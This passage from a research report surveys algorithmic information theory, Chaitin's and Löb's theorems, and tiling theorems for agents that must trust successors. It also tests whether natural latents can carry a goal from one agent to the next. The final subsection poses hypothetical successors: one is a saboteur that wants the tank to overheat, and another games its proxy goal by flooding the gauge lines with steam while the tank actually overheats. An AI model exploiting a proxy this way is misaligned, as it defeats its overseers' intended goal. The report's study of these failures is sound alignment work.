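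This is progress on estimation, but the result is about the average behaviour of random networks, not how an estimator judges its own arguments. No one appears to have published a general estimator with all six properties, or a working version of the reflection rule.

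## Can information measured by program length reach Gödel and Löb?

The measures of information so far all start from a probability distribution. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, measures the information in a single string without using a distribution. It has its own version of natural latents, and it leads to a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from which Löb's theorem follows.

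### The information in one string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. The chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter exists is below one in a million. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages.

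Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The algorithmic mutual information of x and y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing the two strings together. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows that the chain rule holds up to a constant if we condition on the shortest program for x rather than on x itself.

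Since K measures a program's length but not its running time, it treats provable facts much as entropy does. The first n digits of pi have a complexity of at most about log n bits, plus a small correction, however long they take to compute. Soundness instances look just as uninformative, as an original example shows. If PA proves only truths, then the truth-values of its first million soundness instances, with 1 for true, form a list of a million 1s, which a very short program can print. The list therefore contains almost no information by this measure, yet an agent that could rely on it would have much of the trust it needs. The short program exists whether or not the agent can tell that it prints the right list.

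### Natural latents without probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents the program-length version of Wentworth and Lorell's theory. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that favours the shortest programs that reproduce its observations. In the paper's story, a customer and a bartender are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings another drink of the kind the customer expected. The puzzle is how they agree on what counts as the same kind of drink after so little communication.

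Each drink that they have both seen is a string xᵢ. A fixed machine computes xᵢ from a shared string and a further string φᵢ, which supplies the details of that one drink. The two conditions are:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the φᵢ together are within ε bits of the shortest input from which the machine can produce every xᵢ.
- **Redundancy:** for each i separately, Λ′ and φ′ᵢ are within ε′ bits of the shortest input from which the machine can produce xᵢ alone.

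If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then K(Λ′|Λ) is at most on the order of ε + ε′ + log K(x), where x is the whole collection of strings. So a short program computes the redundant string from the mediating one. The proof uses the same diagrams as the probabilistic version, with program lengths in place of entropies, and the logarithmic term accounts for the small errors that the steps add.

For an original example, let Λ be 10,000 coin tosses, and make two strings by appending a separate set of 10,000 fresh tosses to each of two copies of Λ. Almost certainly, each string has a complexity of about 20,000 bits and the pair about 30,000, so their mutual information is about 10,000 bits. Λ with one set of fresh tosses is about as short as any description of the corresponding string, and Λ with both sets is about as short as any description of the pair, so Λ is a natural latent.

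The theory is less fragile here because the customer and the bartender need the same strings but not the same probabilities. In the earlier counterexample, Alice and Bob had almost the same beliefs about a channel but very different latents. Here they would look at one actual input and output, which either match or don't, and both would find the same latent. If they use different machines, the length of the program that translates between them adds to the errors.

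The logarithmic error makes this version too coarse for a single soundness instance, whose truth value is only one bit. Any connection with self-trust must come from longer strings or from a different use of K.

### Why a theory cannot prove that a string is very complex

Both conditions rule out a much shorter description, and Chaitin showed that claims of this kind are usually impossible to prove. His argument adapts Berry's paradox, in which the ten-word phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" defines that integer.

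Let T be a theory such as PA or ZFC, and let L be a whole number. Consider a program that goes through all the proofs in T, one by one, until it finds a proof of "K(y) > L" for some particular y. It then prints y. Its length has two parts:

1. The instructions, including a proof-checker for T, take a fixed number of bits, c.
2. The number L takes 2⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1 bits, in a code that marks where the number ends. The brackets mean rounding down.

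Suppose c is 5,000, the figure Bédard uses to illustrate the complexity of ZFC, and let L be 5,025. Writing L takes 25 bits, so the whole program is 5,025 bits long. If T proved that some string has a complexity above 5,025, the program would eventually find such a proof and print the string. The string would then have a 5,025-bit program, and T could prove this through a step-by-step verification of the run, which would contradict the first proof. So if T is consistent, it never proves that any string has a complexity above 5,025.

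Nearly all long strings do have a higher complexity. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰²⁶ programs of at most 5,025 bits, but 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ strings of 6,000 bits, so the unprovable statement is false for fewer than one in 2⁹⁷⁴ of those strings.

Chaitin's theorem therefore limits what an agent can prove about natural latents. This application of the theorem is original. In the coin-toss example, if T proved that Λ mediates to within 20,000 bits, it would also prove that the pair has a complexity of at least about 10,000 bits, which it cannot do. Someone who watched the tosses can still be almost certain that Λ is a natural latent, but a proof-based agent could not act on that near-certainty.

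Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* gives counterexamples to the idea that the limit L measures how much a theory can prove, so an agent could not choose which of two theories to rely on by comparing their limits.

Program length may not be essential to the theorem. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko et al., 2013) describes another proof, which constructs a self-referential program p such that, for any other program q, PA cannot refute the claim that p and q behave alike. So for any string, PA cannot rule out that p prints it. If p is k bits long, PA therefore cannot prove that any string has complexity above k. The limit comes from what PA cannot prove about p's behavior, and length is used only in the last step.

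### From counting strings to Löb's theorem

Chaitin's theorem shows that unprovable truths exist but does not identify one. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) proves that an algorithm can compute a suitable limit from a theory's axioms, but that no algorithm can find, for every such theory, a string whose shortest program is longer than the limit. Gödel's second theorem identifies a specific unprovable statement, the theory's own consistency. *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Kritchman and Raz, 2010) derives the second theorem from Chaitin's by a counting argument.

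In the paradox, a teacher announces an exam for next week and adds that the students won't know the day in advance. It can't be on Friday, because they would know by Thursday night. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday.

Kritchman and Raz take a limit L from Chaitin's theorem and consider the integers from 0 to 2ᴸ⁺¹. Let m be the number of these integers whose complexity exceeds L; m corresponds to the day of the exam. It is at least 1, because there are 2ᴸ⁺¹ + 1 integers and at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs of up to L bits.

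If m is exactly 1, every integer but one has a short program, and T can prove this by running those programs. T also proves that m is at least 1, so it can conclude that the remaining integer has a complexity above L. By Chaitin's theorem, T is then inconsistent. So m is at least 2 if T is consistent, and T can carry out this whole argument itself.

Now suppose T also proves its own consistency. It then proves that m is at least 2, and it can repeat the argument. Once T has proved m ≥ i, it reasons as follows, with □ standing for provability in T:

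1. Suppose m = i. Then all but i of the integers have programs of at most L bits.
2. Running those programs proves that they print what they should, so for each of these integers y, □(K(y) ≤ L).
3. By necessitation, □(m ≥ i).
4. By distribution, □(K(x) > L) for each of the remaining i integers x.
5. By Chaitin's theorem, T is inconsistent. But T has proved that it is consistent, so m is not i, and therefore m ≥ i + 1.

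Eventually T proves that m is greater than the number of integers on the list, which is a contradiction. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

Anthropic's model Claude has written a formal proof along these lines, which the program Agda checked. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, reports that the proof removes integers from the list one at a time instead of counting, and uses the consistency of T exactly once for each removal. The proof also turns Chaitin's theorem into an explicit procedure that converts any proof of "K(y) > L" into a proof of 0 = 1.

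The last step is the derivation of Löb's theorem given earlier, which applies Gödel's second theorem to T with ¬P as an extra axiom. A measure of information therefore leads to the Löbian obstacle, so information theory does bear on it.

However, the measure contributes only two facts to this chain: the search program is short, and there are too few short programs to produce all the integers. The predicate □, its properties, and the assumption about consistency all come from logic. K assigns a number to a string but does not show which statements about that number T can prove.

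The chain doesn't use natural latents. Each statement in it concerns the complexity of a single integer, so the chain doesn't involve mediation, redundancy or even mutual information. Chaitin's theorem applies in the same way to two identical complex strings, whose natural latent is the whole string, and to two independent ones, whose natural latent is empty.

Kritchman and Raz suggest that the students tacitly assume they can prove their own reasoning consistent. Believing it is consistent is enough to rule out Friday, but they would have to prove it to rule out Thursday as well.

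The counting argument has the same structure as the chains of trust between agents. This follows from an extension of the proof that is original to this report. If we add the consistency of T to T as an axiom, the larger theory proves m ≥ 2. To prove m ≥ 3 this way, we must also add the consistency of the larger theory as an axiom, and L must be large enough for that theory too. Each further step requires another such axiom, just as each agent in a line needs a stronger theory than its successor's.

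### Can axioms about complexity supply the missing trust?

Chaitin's theorem also suggests a way to obtain new axioms. An agent can toss a coin n times to get a string x, then add the axiom that x has a complexity of at least n − 1,000. The axiom is false with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and if n is large, PA could not have proved it. The agent might hope to prove the consistency of PA by adding enough of these nearly certain axioms.

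Bienvenu and colleagues prove that this doesn't work. Suppose PA proves that at most a fraction δ of the possible axioms are false, and suppose more than a fraction δ of them would each allow PA to prove some statement S. At least one of those helpful axioms must then be true, so PA can prove S without choosing an axiom at random. If PA can't already prove S, the chance that a random axiom will help is therefore no greater than the accepted risk that the axiom is false. The same holds when several axioms are chosen in turn. Random axioms can probably shorten some proofs, but they aren't a reliable way to prove any particular new theorem.

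Carefully chosen axioms about complexity are far more powerful. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if we add every true statement of the form "x has complexity above n" to PA, the resulting theory can prove every true statement that a single counterexample would refute, including the consistency of PA, assuming PA is consistent. It is enough to add one such axiom for each n, if we pick the right string each time. But no program can list all the true statements of this form, and adding them for most strings of every length can still leave the theory weak.

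An agent that did obtain the consistency of PA as an axiom could rely on a successor's PA-proofs of any statement that a single counterexample would refute. For each such statement P, the agent could prove □P → P, where □ means provability in PA. If P were false, PA could verify the counterexample, so a PA-proof of P would make PA inconsistent. However, Löb's theorem would still apply to a successor that also had the new axiom.

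### Levin's limit on completing arithmetic

A more ambitious agent might try to complete PA by adding axioms until the theory decides every sentence. No program can list the axioms of a consistent completion, but other methods might still work, just as coin tosses easily generate long incompressible strings that programs can't. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, although random choices from a list of pairs of axioms complete it consistently 99% of the time. He asks whether dice, or perhaps mathematical intuition, could do the same for PA.

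His answer uses the halting probability, Ω, which is the probability that a universal computer eventually stops if coin tosses supply its program. The first n bits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits stop. We can find out which ones by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ᵏ to a total whenever a k-bit program stops. Once the total reaches the number given by those n bits, no other program of up to n bits can stop, because it would push the total above Ω.

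Levin proves that any method that answers every n-bit question without ever contradicting PA must have nearly n bits of mutual information with the first bits of Ω. Computation cannot increase a string's information about Ω by more than a constant, and a random string has k bits of such information with probability only about 2⁻ᵏ. A program that tosses coins therefore succeeds with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, apart from a small correction. For 100-bit questions, that is less than one in 10³⁰.

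To cover intuition and every other physical process, Levin also postulates that if n bits are enough to define a mathematical sequence and k bits are enough to locate another sequence in the physical world, the two sequences share at most about n + k bits of information. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) separates this philosophical assumption from the mathematics, and notes that the two together imply that nobody can physically obtain a completion of PA.

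Levin's theorem rules out producing a full completion of PA, which is much more than an agent needs. To act on one proof, the agent needs one soundness instance, a single bit that a coin toss would get right half the time. The agent's difficulty is knowing whether the bit is right, and even a full completion would not settle that. If PA is consistent, some of its completions include the statement that PA is inconsistent, and Levin's theorem applies to these completions as well as to the true one.

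The theorem resembles a claim about natural latents, since every completion contains much the same information about which programs stop. The following comparison is original to this report. To be redundant, that information would have to be easy to compute from each completion alone. Levin reports that some ways of answering all the questions leave nearly all n bits of Ω unspecified, because extracting the information also requires knowing the complexity of the answers. The program-length theorem is too coarse to reveal this failure. A list of answers to all n-bit questions has 2ⁿ entries, so the theorem's error term, log K(x), can be about n bits, as large as the information about Ω itself.

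## Is there a part of self-trust that a theory of abstraction can help with?

The Löbian obstacle arises because the agent in the chemical plant will not act without a proof. An agent that weighs probabilities can accept some risk that its successor's reasoning is wrong. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust without mentioning proofs. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other in any of the ways on a given list. The two agents may be the same agent at different times. A design tiles if its earlier stages trust its later ones.

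Stuart Armstrong is credited with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An original example shows one place where the proof breaks down. Suppose □A means "the reasoner gives A a probability of at least 90%". If A → B and A each have a probability of exactly 90%, B may have a probability of only 80%. Distribution, a property that Löb's proof uses twice, therefore fails. It would hold if □A meant certainty, so avoiding Löb's theorem this way depends on the reasoner acting on less than certainty. Armstrong did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

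### Three tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In the standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. Omega asks the agent for $10 on heads, and on tails pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10, or $45, so a UDT agent pays when asked. An agent that updates on seeing heads finds only a $10 loss and refuses. Before the toss, that agent would have welcomed a device that forced it to pay, so its design does not tile.

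The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, a list of responses to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The theorem assumes a fair environment, meaning that an agent's success depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so the two are worth the same, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another.

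UDT 1.0 can go wrong because it chooses each action separately, while uncertain about its other choices. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and is then told to press again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with a probability above 2/3, it presses red. It would choose to modify itself on the first round to guarantee green on the second. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too, because the agent trusts itself only under the assumption that its decisions are good.

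In the third theorem, the agent reasons about how it will decide. Each self-modification can fix only one later response and cannot trigger further modifications. To see how the proof works, suppose the agent in the plant could install a lock today that forces valve 7 shut if an alarm sounds tomorrow.

1. By a finer fairness assumption, installing the lock is worth the same as pretending to install it and then shutting the valve tomorrow anyway.
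2. That is worth at most as much as the best possible pair, consisting of an ordinary action today and a response tomorrow.
3. The agent assumes that it would do at least as well if tomorrow's response were whatever a search for the best pair selects.
4. It also assumes that a search for tomorrow's best response alone would select the same thing.
5. It is certain that it will choose by such a search tomorrow, so the plan in step 4 amounts to taking the best ordinary action today.

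The lock is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent works out how it will decide when the alarm sounds, but never what it will do. Step 3 still requires it to estimate the result as highly as if it had worked out the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They add that the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and that the known framework for this is not computationally feasible.

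Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach before the 2025 paper because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He still thought that reasoning like Löb's could matter for cooperation between agents. Some work on proofs continues. *Working through a small tiling result* describes a program that achieves basic tiling by proving that safety proofs will exist later, instead of proving safety directly, but predicts that the method will be brittle.

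### Agents that have not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues would like to extend their theorems to logical inductors, but UDT works poorly with them. A UDT agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. The agent should therefore learn from its calculations, though not in every case. In a variant of Omega's game, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. Nobody has worked out how to draw this distinction for calculations, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation.

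One candidate is the inductor's entire list of prices. But a sentence stating tomorrow's whole list is too long to have a price today. Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction prices such sentences so that each day's change is an ordinary Bayesian update on the new list. Today's price then equals the average of tomorrow's possible prices, as with the detective's credences. However, an inductor could satisfy these rules by being certain that its prices will never change, so Demski and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete.

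An earlier theorem covers an agent that acts on an inductor's prices. Over a fixed number of steps, the agent learns to expect at least as much from its own choices as from any efficient rule that ignores both the environment and the prices. It can work out in advance what such a rule would do, but it could not do this for a successor as capable as itself. The proof also assumes that the agent would judge its options well after taking an action it would not normally take, although it gets no feedback on actions it never takes. The result does not extend to ever longer periods, because small doubts accumulate. An agent that is 99% sure of continuing at each of 300 stages has about a 5% chance of completing them all. For systems built on language models, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise lists long sequences of updates as an open question.

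Two later works relax assumptions of the 2025 theorems. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, his follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the earlier theorems treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 manuscript, is meant to remove the assumption of logical omniscience. It lists no author or institution, and no one appears to have publicly checked its proofs, so its theorems are best treated as proposals.

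The manuscript's first step is simple and looks right. If the agent's estimate in step 3 of the proof is too low by at most ε, and the other steps hold exactly, its preference for self-modification is also at most ε. The manuscript then argues that the average error shrinks to zero over many rounds of learning. This requires either restrictions on how the agent's choices affect one another or a commitment to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though ever more rarely. In a chemical plant, some of those combinations would cause the accident the agent is supposed to prevent. A small average error also doesn't rule out a large error in a single, irreversible decision.

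The manuscript leaves open the case of a successor with its own inductor, which would require comparing two sets of prices. It suggests that the predecessor could pass on the structure of the questions that matter for its decisions, instead of predicting what the successor will do. The predecessor and successor would then need a shared vocabulary.

### Trusting what one cannot predict

A beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move. He is confident about the result, which he can describe without mentioning the moves. Under the Vingean principle, an agent should trust a successor in this way, approving it because of its general properties. According to Moser and colleagues, researchers studying such agents look for ways to reason about successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative. An agent that approved only successors whose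 every action it could predict would be extremely conservative.

To reason this way, the agent has to describe what its successor will achieve without specifying how. Choosing the terms for that description is a problem of abstraction. The tiling theorems assume the terms are fixed, since the same measure of utility appears in every step and the agent is certain that its later self will maximise it. But a successor that has learned a better theory of the plant may have no variable for "the temperature of the tank", so the claim that it will keep that temperature low would have no clear meaning.

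Demski's work has moved towards this case. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a research training programme, describes a project on when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing the progress of AI. The page lists natural latents among the useful background for applicants, but describes existing safety arguments from natural abstractions as highly informal.

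### Handing over a goal

We can apply the translation theorem to a predecessor (Alice) and its successor (Bob). Suppose the two agents make the same predictions about two observables, the variables in the predecessor's goal are natural latents over those observables, and the successor's latents mediate between the observables. Then the successor's latents determine the variables in the predecessor's goal. This application and the rest of this subsection are original to this report.

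Suppose the predecessor's goal is to prevent the tank from overheating, and two gauges at opposite ends of the tank each read "hot" or "cool". The predecessor thinks the tank is overheated 10% of the time and each gauge is independently wrong one time in a thousand. Let G be whether the tank is overheated. G mediates exactly, and each gauge alone leaves about 0.009 bits of uncertainty about G. The theorem therefore guarantees that the successor's latents leave at most about 0.018 bits of uncertainty about G.

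The successor has a different theory, in which the gauges fail only when steam gets into the lines to both. Each then reads "hot" or "cool" at random.

| Successor's latent | Probability | Gauge readings | Chance that G is "overheated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, low | 89.7% | Both "cool" | Almost 0% |
| Normal, high | 9.9% | Both "hot" | Almost 100% |
| Steam in the lines | 0.4% | Each random | About 30% |

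These probabilities give the same predictions for the two gauges as the predecessor's theory. The last column gives the predecessor's probability for G, assuming the latent reveals nothing about G beyond what the readings do. Knowing the successor's latent then leaves only about 0.0035 bits of uncertainty about G, well within the bound. If the successor translates "overheated" as "normal, high", it is wrong in about 0.12% of cases. The predecessor can establish the bound without having thought of steam.

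The observables could also be the plant's state at handover and its state a year later. Wentworth and Lorell expect the natural latent between distant times to be whatever stays the same while everything else gets scrambled, such as the amount of mercury in a sealed circuit. This makes concepts of lasting things easy to pass on. But goals usually concern things that actions can change, such as next year's temperature, which depends on what the successor does. For a goal like that, observables in different places at the same time are a better choice.

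### What must the predecessor already believe?

The guarantee depends on facts about the successor that the predecessor has to establish, including that the successor's latents mediate. Suppose the successor just stores a table of probabilities for the four possible pairs of gauge readings. It predicts the gauges perfectly but has no hidden variables, which is equivalent to having a constant latent. The mediation error is then 0.45 bits and the bound rises to 0.47 bits, which is the predecessor's entire uncertainty about G. To rule this out, the predecessor needs to know something about how the successor works inside, which it can't learn from seeing that the successor forecasts well.

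Another requirement is that the two agents make the same predictions, but a successor worth building should predict better. Suppose the successor works out from the design of the pump that the tank cannot overheat. It still expects each gauge to be wrong one time in a thousand, but now considers those errors independent, so a constant mediates perfectly between the gauges and the successor no longer needs a concept of overheating. Nothing is lost if the deduction is correct, but if it is wrong, the successor has no variable for the one thing its predecessor wanted it to prevent.

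When a successor knows more only because it has seen more evidence, the predecessor can compare the beliefs they each held before that evidence arrived. A coherent predecessor also expects its own later self to update correctly. But when the successor has computed more from the same evidence, the two may share no earlier coherent distribution. To believe that the successor's revised predictions are improvements, the predecessor has to trust the successor's reasoning, and that trust is what it was trying to justify.

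The successor's actions cause a further difficulty. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other observables, so the predecessor need not predict which valves the successor will open. But tomorrow's gauge readings depend on those valves. The two agents could instead agree on what the gauges would read for each valve setting, and apply the theorem to each setting separately.

The agents have to agree on what would happen if somebody set valve 7 regardless of the tank's temperature. Ordinary conditional probabilities are not enough for this, because if a competent successor opens the valve only when the tank is cool, its opening the valve is evidence that the tank is cool. The agents need a causal model, which Wentworth asked for in 2019 but the 2025 theorem does not use. They also need reliable beliefs about settings that neither of them has tried, and the difficulty of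 getting such beliefs also limits tiling for logical inductors.

These requirements are still more modest than accepting every soundness instance. They concern two observables, they can hold approximately, and the predecessor can partly test them by comparing forecasts. But they are claims about the successor's reasoning, and the theorem assumes them.

### Successors with new concepts

A successor may also describe the world in terms that its predecessor lacks. In *Coherent Care*, Demski notes that UDT needs a prior, which the agent must supply. He wants to study decision problems in which the set of events an agent can describe changes from one decision to the next, because this seems important for trust between humans and AIs. He adds that assuming a prior seems to be a serious drawback in such cases.

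Most of his hope for progress on this comes from Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which has much in common with the theory of natural latents. Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to keep this pile small. If questions about fluids and about animal populations both require differential equations, putting the equations in their own notebook helps. Eisenstat proved that any two systems that come close enough to the ideal contain approximately the same variables, so their users can translate between them.

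The variables in these notebooks do not have to be definable in terms of the original questions, so the theory still applies if a successor adds new concepts. Condensation also keeps variables that matter to only one question, which natural latents leave out. But a predecessor still needs similar beliefs, namely that its successor organises its knowledge around the same questions and does so efficiently.

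### The same concepts with a different goal

Suppose an engineer replaces the successor with a saboteur that has the same theory of steam and gauges but wants the tank to overheat. Its latents and predictions are the same, so the bound is still 0.018 bits, and the saboteur understands what its predecessor wanted to prevent. Both also hold for a successor that has the right goal but makes mistakes in its proofs about valve 7. A tiling argument would still have to establish that the successor pursues the translated goal and reasons well about how to achieve it.

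Even an honest and competent successor can go wrong if it pursues an approximate translation. In this last original example, the successor translates "overheated" as "normal, high" and discovers it can run the plant harder by letting steam into the gauge lines. By its translation, the tank is never overheated while the lines contain steam. If the predecessor's estimate for that state still holds, the tank is in fact overheated about 30% of the time. The translation was wrong in 0.12% of cases when steam was rare, but the successor has now made steam the normal condition. An entropy bound is an average over the situations the predecessor expected, and a capable successor may have good reason to create different ones.
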